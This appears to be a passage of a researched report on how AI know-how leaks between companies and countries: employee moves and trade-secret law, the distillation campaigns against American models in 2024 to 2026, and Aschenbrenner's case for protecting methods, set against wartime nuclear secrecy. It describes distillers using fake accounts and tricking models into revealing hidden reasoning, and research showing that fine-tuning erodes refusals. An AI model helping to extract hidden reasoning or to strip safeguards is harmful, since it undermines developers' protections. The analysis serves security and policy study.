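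Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Lin concluded that xAI had described possible misconduct by departing employees but very little by OpenAI. xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to take anything, or that they used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI. The ruling did not establish what had happened to the files, and Lin allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

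Hiring several people from one competitor is ordinary business. To win a case against the new employer, the old one has to connect the hiring to a particular secret that the new employer improperly acquired or used, and the new employer holds most of the evidence. This makes cases like xAI's hard to bring even when the suspicion is justified. The requirement to identify a particular secret also protects engineers from a former employer that just resents their leaving.

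### What an employee may take

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law prohibits taking it by theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, but allows people to work out the same information independently or by taking apart a product they lawfully bought.

An employee's general skill is not a trade secret. Someone who has learned at one company how to find the fault in a stalled training run may use that skill at the next, but may not take the first company's code, documents or list of experimental results.

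Trade secret cases are harder when employees carry the information in memory. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether he could brief the staff about Google's intranet, and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. He was still a Google employee himself, and his contract barred him from related work elsewhere. His answer was also only partly right, because a specific secret remains protected even if somebody has memorised it. An engineer who reproduces a confidential training recipe from memory can therefore be liable, but this is much harder to prove than copying files, because remembering a recipe leaves no entry in a log.

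Many companies elsewhere avoid this problem with a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google are based, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872. A law that took effect in 2024 extended the refusal to clauses signed in other states. California courts also won't block a move on the theory that a former employee would inevitably disclose secrets in a similar new job, though courts in some other states have. An employer in California needs evidence of actual or threatened misuse, such as copied files.

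There is a respectable case for this policy. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that free movement of engineers helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology district around Boston, because each company lost some knowledge but gained from everyone else's. Non-competes do reduce this movement. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that this reduced inventors' movement between employers by about 8% relative to other states, and by more among narrow specialists. Leading AI researchers are very narrow specialists themselves, so the larger effect is the more relevant one for them.

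Britain allows non-competes if they are reasonable, and employers can also keep departing staff on paid leave, known as garden leave. In April 2025 *Business Insider* reported that London-based Google DeepMind had bound some staff for six months and some senior researchers for a year, sometimes on full pay.

A researcher's methods become outdated during leave, just as stolen methods do over time. If the methods start a year ahead of the new employer's, six months of leave cuts the gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold, and a year eliminates it. This assumes that the researcher has only methods to offer. A researcher with good judgement about which experiments to run will still have it after a year, though they may be slightly out of practice.

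### Who moved in 2025 and 2026

In its *State of Talent Report* for 2025, the investment firm SignalFire used online career profiles to compare employee retention at the leading laboratories. It counted how many of the employees each company had hired at least two years earlier had stayed for two years.

| Company | Share of employees still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
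| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

At these rates, between a fifth and a third of new staff leave within two years, and many go to direct competitors. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. These ratios partly reflect company size, since a larger company has more people who could leave. Online profiles also don't show what anyone worked on.

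In the summer of 2025 Meta set out to buy expertise through hiring. In a June memo, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 new recruits to a "superintelligence" group. Seven came from OpenAI, including people who had worked on its reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of a coding company, Windsurf, and hired its chief executive and part of its research team. In January 2026 three founding members of Thinking Machines, a company started by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI.

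In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States. Some researchers who do leave are very senior. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Tencent later appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist.

The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has changed more than the number leaving. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 reported that arrivals of AI researchers and developers had fallen by 89% since 2017, with most of the decline in the latest year. A country that attracts fewer foreign researchers has fewer who can take its methods home, but it also loses the work they would have done.

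China's strongest teams depend less on returning staff than one might expect. In April 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, at Stanford's Hoover Institution, examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. This fits other evidence that DeepSeek worked out most of R1's method itself. Chinese companies also worry about losing staff. In March 2025 *The Information* reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding passports.

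These counts don't measure how much secret knowledge moved, since one person who ran a laboratory's largest training jobs may matter more than fifty who built its website. Still, moves are this common and Ding's case was the first of its kind to end in a conviction, so it is safe to assume that employees take far more know-how with them in their heads than in stolen files.

### What people carry that a paper leaves out

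In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser whose design was public. He found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone, and every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. The papers omitted details, such as the length of certain wires, that their authors had not realised were important.

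Training a large model involves similar knowledge. A rare public record of this is the engineers' logbook that Meta published for OPT, a language model it trained in 2021 and early 2022. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. At times the model's error suddenly rose, and the engineers had to decide whether to wait, reduce the size of the training updates or go back to an earlier saved version. Much of this was guesswork, and a wrong guess wasted days on about a thousand chips. Someone who had worked on several such runs would guess better. They would also know which promising ideas had failed at full scale, information that companies almost never publish.

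Hiring moves knowledge between companies, but it is hard to measure how much. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal, in *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), studied patents before and after inventors changed employers. A hiring company's citations of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 219%, compared with similar patents whose inventors had not moved. Almost half of that increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work, and their role faded surprisingly slowly. So the new colleagues learned something, but the company still depended heavily on the person it had hired. Patents are a poor record of secrets, since a patent makes the invention public.

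Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which then caught up with TSMC unusually fast. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's highest court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had already started mass-producing an advanced type of chip, slightly before TSMC did. Samsung also had thousands of engineers and spent heavily, so nobody can say how much of its progress was due to Liang.

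Meta's 2025 recruits are the nearest equivalent in AI. The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and Meta said that its new methods needed less than a tenth of the compute to match Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier. Anson Ho's best guess is that a year of ordinary progress across the field also brings a tenfold gain, once post-training is included. Meta had fallen behind, and the recruits may mainly have brought it back up to the usual pace. That could still have been worth the money for a company with huge data centres and disappointing models.

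Secret documents have sometimes reached a rival without experienced people to go with them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American atomic bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi noted in a 1995 paper on tacit knowledge in weapons design that the Soviet Union still took four years to test a copy, about as long as the Americans had taken to build the original. A shortage of uranium caused part of the delay, and the historian David Holloway estimated that spying had saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The documents were useful, but only to a state prepared to build an entire industry to use them.

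### Why 14,000 pages produced so little

Ding's case seems at first to support the view that documents are worth little without the people who wrote them. He had done nearly all his copying by April 2023, but investors turned him down that month because he couldn't explain the implementation well enough. He also had personal experience, but only of part of the system. The recruiter in China had already told him that one company thought he lacked experience in developing graphics chips. Another company had said that people from Google might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google built most of its infrastructure itself.

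That second comment probably explains a good deal. The TPU documents describe a chip that Google designs for its own machines and runs with its own software. Copying the system would require a factory to make the chips and teams to rebuild every layer. Someone using Nvidia or Chinese chips could borrow ideas about dividing up work or recovering from failures, but would have to redo most of the details. Reasoning training was much easier to pass on because it didn't depend on one company's hardware.

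But the case is a weak test of how useful such documents are, because hardly anyone tried to use them. When Google shut Ding out, Zhisuan had been running for only a few months and had three employees, little money and no known supply of the thousands of chips its plan required. It would have failed to build a supercomputer in that time even with help from Google's engineers. And if Ding never opened the files, as the defence maintained, their contents could not have made a difference.

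A large Chinese chip or cloud company would have been a better test. It would already employ people who had built big clusters and knew where their own designs were failing. They could search the 14,000 pages for answers to particular questions, skip whatever applied only to Google's hardware, and learn which approaches Google had tried and rejected. Zhisuan listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer. There is no evidence that Sugon received any of the files, but they could have saved an organisation like it years of work.

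Ding's files could matter only by helping such a developer train better models sooner. Any dangerous ability would come later, from those models, so the harm from this kind of theft is slow and hard to trace.

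## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Ding needed a job at Google to reach its documents, but an outsider with only a paid account can collect the answers of a company's model and train another model on them. Since 2024, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of using this technique, called distillation, on an enormous scale.

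### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in 2015. In their version, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 95% and Sydney 4%. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

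Here q(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all words. The student learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is the most plausible wrong answer.

That requires access to the teacher's internal numbers, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains. Customers normally see only the finished text, so outsiders use a cruder version, ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict each word the teacher wrote.

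A student model learns much more from reasoning text than from bare answers. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, which gives the student about ten bits of information and doesn't show how to solve the problem. A worked solution of several thousand words corrects the student at every word and includes examples of choosing an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again.

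OpenAI tested this by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks, using either a teacher's exact reasoning or a summary of it. It published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that the students given the exact reasoning did better, even after some reinforcement learning of their own. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, which supports its policy of hiding the reasoning. In OpenAI's own attack tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in September, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated agent is going wrong.

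A teacher model can also help without supplying text to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to remove errors from training data or to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A strong grader is useful for tasks that no simple rule can check, such as converting a large program into another programming language.

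### Why it is neither theft of weights nor a leak of methods

In distillation, no file of weights leaves the company. OpenAI stressed this in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, its account of a campaign that began in July 2026. The operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption, entered a database or reached stored conversations. Security that protects the weights from theft does not stop a customer from copying the model by asking it questions.

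The company's methods also stay secret. A student trained on the teacher's solutions may become good at programming by imitating some of the behaviour those methods produced, but its developer does not learn how the company chose its data, designed the network or kept thousands of chips working together.

Distillation gives the follower a less complete copy of a model than stolen weights would. The benefit is also less durable than that of a stolen training method, because the follower has to collect answers again each time the leader improves its model.

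### What the American companies and agencies allege

The accusations began with DeepSeek. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

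Anthropic published the first detailed count in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. The token estimates in the table assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a range that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI used in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

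| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 130 to 325 billion |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The campaigns reached American models through resellers and false accounts, and some tricked the models into revealing reasoning that their developers had hidden. Anthropic said it had matched account data to senior Moonshot staff and to particular DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

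The US government soon made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "core" of their development strategy. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. Anthropic had said in February that it had no evidence of direct government coordination, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*, but the government could have known about the campaigns without coordinating them.

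At the end of September, OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign it had disrupted to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

The most recent allegation concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on Astra's outputs. *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Deccan Chronicle, identifies the models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced six days later. Both came out six or seven weeks after Astra, which is far too short a time to pretrain a large model but enough for a round of fine-tuning.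 The report relies on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has published technical evidence for it. If the report is right, Astra's answers may explain part of the jump in K3.1 Pro's hacking score, along with Moonshot's own reinforcement learning.

### The advisory's dates do not fit

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, when most of the 12 did not exist yet. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), for example, dates GPT-5's test results to August 2025.

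| Models on the advisory's list for DeepSeek | When customers could first use them | Could they have helped train the original R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No, and too late for the stated period |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No, and too late for the stated period |

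The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product.

Charitably, the agencies may have used two names to cover several models, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing versions of V3 until that December. Even then, three of the source models came out after mid-2025. The advisory also specifically describes R1 as "released in early 2025", and eight of the 12 source models could not have influenced that version.

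The abilities on the list include legal work, creative writing, coaching and following rules, but not mathematics or competitive programming, where R1 did best. DeepSeek's published recipe used reinforcement learning for those two and ordinary examples for subjects such as writing. If the list is accurate, it suggests that American models helped to broaden R1's abilities rather than supplying its main one.

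The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. The figure was incomplete, but DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI released under a licence that allows this kind of use.

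None of this clears DeepSeek, because the agencies may have good intelligence that they cannot publish, and the companies' accounts describe large campaigns in 2025 and 2026. But the advisory cites the "sheer scale" of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, and the number of tokens collected does not measure how much they improved a model.

### The replies from China

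DeepSeek had already told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented on the Astra report a day after it appeared, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

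Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a fuller Chinese reply, accusing the Americans of a double standard. American universities trained Alpaca and Vicuna on answers from OpenAI's models, and the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

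The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but it does not disprove the campaigns. The Cursor example is also weak, since Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their answers. Fudan University's technical point is stronger. DeepSeek's more efficient network designs could not have come from Claude's answers, because a model's answers don't contain its design. The same article concedes that ending distillation could leave Chinese developers short of high-quality synthetic data for a while.

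### How much of a model's ability comes from its teacher

Nobody outside the accused companies can directly measure how much distillation improved their models. CNAS explains that the right experiment would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would take hundreds of millions of dollars and data that analysts don't have. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, but that may be because those skills are easier to copy or because Chinese companies worked hardest on the skills customers pay for.

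CNAS still thinks the contribution is large, because competitive companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble without a benefit, and because China has a much smaller industry than America for paying experts to write training examples. This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, though a company may also do it just because it is cheaper than hiring mathematicians. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) gives that explanation. Its author works at the American developer Zyphra, which also distils other companies' models. The paper argues that American laboratories "distil" from paid human experts, and that Chinese laboratories could do the same if they had to.

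The same researcher argues that distilled text mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The starting point matters because in R1's training, the model learned nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts failed. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 16 is then 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, so nearly all the training is wasted. If a few thousand of a teacher's solutions raise its success rate to 10%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, and the model can then improve by itself. A developer without a teacher can instead generate many more attempts and train on the rare successes, which works but takes more compute.

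Lambert similarly thinks that, after the start, a teacher's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts, and generating those attempts accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning. He thought that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. He may be too confident about DeepSeek. At his rate of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's exchanges total 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and about 4 billion were enough to pass much of R1's reasoning to smaller models. Still, some of DeepSeek's requests were for grading and politically safe wording, which would not have taught a model to reason.

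In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation's effect is shrinking as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final performance. He expects it to help most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have influenced Kimi K3, which contradicts the advisory.

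Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to quantifying the benefit of distillation. It guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation narrows the disadvantage of developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute "several times" without removing it. If "several" means three, the tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, which closes about half of it on a logarithmic scale. At the middle rate of algorithmic progress, a rival would get the same threefold gain from all the methods of a company a year ahead.

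"Core" is therefore probably too strong a word for companies that run large reinforcement-learning programmes. But a threefold saving matters a lot to a company that can't buy enough chips, and generating training data on somebody else's computers frees its own for other work. Distillation matters most to independent companies such as Moonshot. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that large Chinese technology companies have plenty of data from their own products, and that losing access to American models would set the others back only temporarily.

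### What a student picks up

DeepSeek's distilled models are the best public test of how much capability distillation transfers. The company fine-tuned Qwen models of several sizes on the examples it had used to train R1, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | MATH, easier mathematics | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
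| 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on easier mathematics but lost nearly two thirds of it on competition problems. The science test also requires knowledge, which small models have less room to store. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could match the full range of abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size.

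Student models can also seem more capable than they are. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the students' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed the students copied ChatGPT's confident style but hardly improved at tasks that were rare in the training examples. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding examples.

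The White House memo similarly claimed that Chinese models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer consistently holds, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. This has probably changed since 2023 because developers now train the student further with reinforcement learning after distillation, which can take it past its teacher on tasks that a computer can check.

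A student model can therefore gain dangerous abilities from a teacher that never gives a harmful answer. The students in OpenAI's experiment learned from defensive security work, which involves much of the same knowledge as attacking. According to the advisory summarised in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan 2026), Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. In September, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It is unknown how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from the American models.

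### Whether the safeguards carry over

Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, but offered no experimental evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, warns more cautiously in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that malicious actors could copy abilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures.

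Research on other models mostly supports them. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on the Alpaca examples, which were written by an OpenAI model and not meant to be harmful. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to about 16%. In 2025 Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning was less safe than the Llama chat model it had started from. In both cases, training on a teacher's useful answers weakened the student's existing refusals.

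But a student can also pick up a teacher's caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students wrote less toxic text after learning from ChatGPT, whose answers were polite. A student will probably learn to refuse if the collected answers include plenty of refusals, but a collection of millions of programming solutions will contain very few.

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, reports that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from unrelated data. A teacher that had been made to prefer owls generated only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both had the same base model. Claude and Kimi have different base models, so Claude's values are unlikely to reach Kimi this way.

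The filters and account checks of the original model's company stay on its servers, as they do when weights leak. But the distilled model's developer can add its own safety training and filters, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro. Weak safeguards in a distilled model are therefore partly the result of its developer's decisions.

### Who can use this route

Training a model on another model's answers costs much less than buying the answers. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, so fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. A data-centre chip that manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 530 hours, so eight of them could finish in three days, for perhaps $1,500. The answers would cost $60,000 at $15 per million tokens, a price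 Anthropic has charged for its mid-range models.

These sums leave out the base model. Alibaba pretrained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as much text as the fine-tuning would use. Small groups can use distillation only because companies such as Alibaba give capable base models away. To build a model near the frontier, a developer also needs a much larger base model and enough chips for its own reinforcement learning. Perhaps a few dozen organisations could use distillation for that purpose.

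A small group also has little reason to deceive an American company, because it can download an open-weight model and collect as much of its reasoning as it likes. Western developers also train on the output of open models. Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. A criminal would usually find it even easier to run the open model directly. Distillation from closed models mainly helps companies that are already close behind the leading developers, and the capabilities they gain reach everyone else when those companies publish their weights.

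Blocking distillers from one company's models may only send them to another's. IBTimes UK reports that the Chinese companies turned to Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. The surest protection is not to sell the model at all, but competitors can still develop similar capabilities. Z.ai had no ordinary way to buy Claude Mythos Preview's answers, yet it caught up with that model's hacking skills within months.

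## The argument that methods need protecting first: Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and its critics

Reasoning training spread without any known theft, and the files Linwei Ding took from Google seem to have helped nobody. Neither case shows what a capable government could do with a steady supply of a leading company's methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for fearing this in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that by 2027 American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs", he argued that these companies had to protect their methods from foreign spies years before they needed to protect model weights equally well.

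### The case for methods first

Aschenbrenner thought weights were important too, because a rival who stole an AGI's weights would match years of work and enormous spending by copying one file. But he thought the weights of 2024 were worth little to China, because GPT-4's weights would not reveal how to train such a model. He most feared the theft of a system that could itself do AI research, which nobody had built yet. He still wanted companies to start work on protecting weights at once, because secure data centres take years to build.

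Aschenbrenner expected researchers to discover the methods for such a system well before anyone finished building it. He thought developers would run short of useful internet text, a limit he called the data wall, and would need new techniques to get past it. These included reinforcement learning, training on text written by models, and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. Companies were already working on these techniques in 2024. If a method leaked in 2025, a rival could use it in every later training run, even if security improved in 2027.

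Aschenbrenner estimated that training methods improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, with further gains from post-training. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default, so keeping their secrets "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". He guessed that American export controls on chips made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese companies, so by his estimates one year of leaked methods would cancel out the effect of the controls.

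The larger figures depend on a long lead. At half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage takes two years of undisclosed progress and a hundredfold one takes four.

Aschenbrenner thought companies were giving this advantage away. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and staff talked about their work at parties. He believed the secrets could still be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could reveal it in an hour's conversation. Companies therefore had to start protecting their methods "yesterday". Otherwise, he predicted, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

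Protecting methods first makes sense in a race between states, since nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet, but it makes less sense for preventing misuse. Claude Mythos Preview was worth stealing for its hacking ability in April 2026, and a criminal could have used it without knowing how Anthropic had trained it.

### The graphite secret of 1940

Aschenbrenner's main precedent comes from the race to build an atomic bomb. A natural-uranium reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, found that graphite would work. His colleague Leo Szilard had the result withheld from publication. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. According to Aschenbrenner, the Germans had no published figure to correct Bothe's mistake, so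 they turned to scarce heavy water, which doomed their bomb project.

Szilard did get physicists to keep their work secret, but only on his second attempt. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard tried in early 1939 to get physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark to withhold work on chain reactions. Most agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not. In April it published an estimate that each splitting uranium atom released three to four neutrons, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. The paper prompted German physicists to alert their government. One capable group outside the agreement was enough to defeat it, much as DeepSeek later defeated OpenAI's secrecy about reasoning models.

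The war made physicists more willing to keep results secret. In 1940 Fermi lost his temper at the idea of hiding the carbon result, but he agreed when an older colleague, George Pegram, asked him to. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission before printing them. Physicists ran the committee without the government. Weart thought that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

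More recent work makes that much less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Both sides had used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures about 20% too high. Bothe's figure, for example, should have been 7.7 millibarns instead of 9.2. (A millibarn is a unit for how readily an atom absorbs a passing neutron.) The corrected figures still show that the German graphite was poor, mainly because it contained boron.

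| Material | Neutron absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, expressed as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, which Bothe tested | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Graphite from a purer Pennsylvania coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| The same, purified further for the first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | None |

In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months, and the army knew about it when it ruled out graphite in February 1942. The army thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Siemens had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and the steel industry badly needed the coke Germany had. The Americans almost gave up on graphite too, but they succeeded after finding an unusually pure coke at a Pennsylvania oil company and using the highest wartime priority to take over a manufacturer's furnaces.

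Fermi's secret figure was 3.0 millibarns, almost exactly right for pure carbon. Park and colleagues think he got it by luck, since his graphite was not pure. If the Germans had seen the figure, they would have had good reason to blame impurities and might have looked harder for cleaner carbon, but they would still have had to find the coke to make it. Secrecy may have added some delay, but the shortage of suitable material probably mattered more. We can only guess how a more confident German programme would have fared in the competition for coke.

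Germany's failure to build a bomb is also weak evidence that secrecy kept its scientists uninformed. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that officials could have received information and not believed it or not passed it on.

A halt in publication can itself reveal secret work. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who worked on the British and American atomic bomb, writes in The New York Review of Books that the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. Flerov concluded that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one.

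### What Soviet spies could and could not supply

Even earlier, in October 1941, a British report saying that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy, but nobody acted on it for about a year. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) says this was because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

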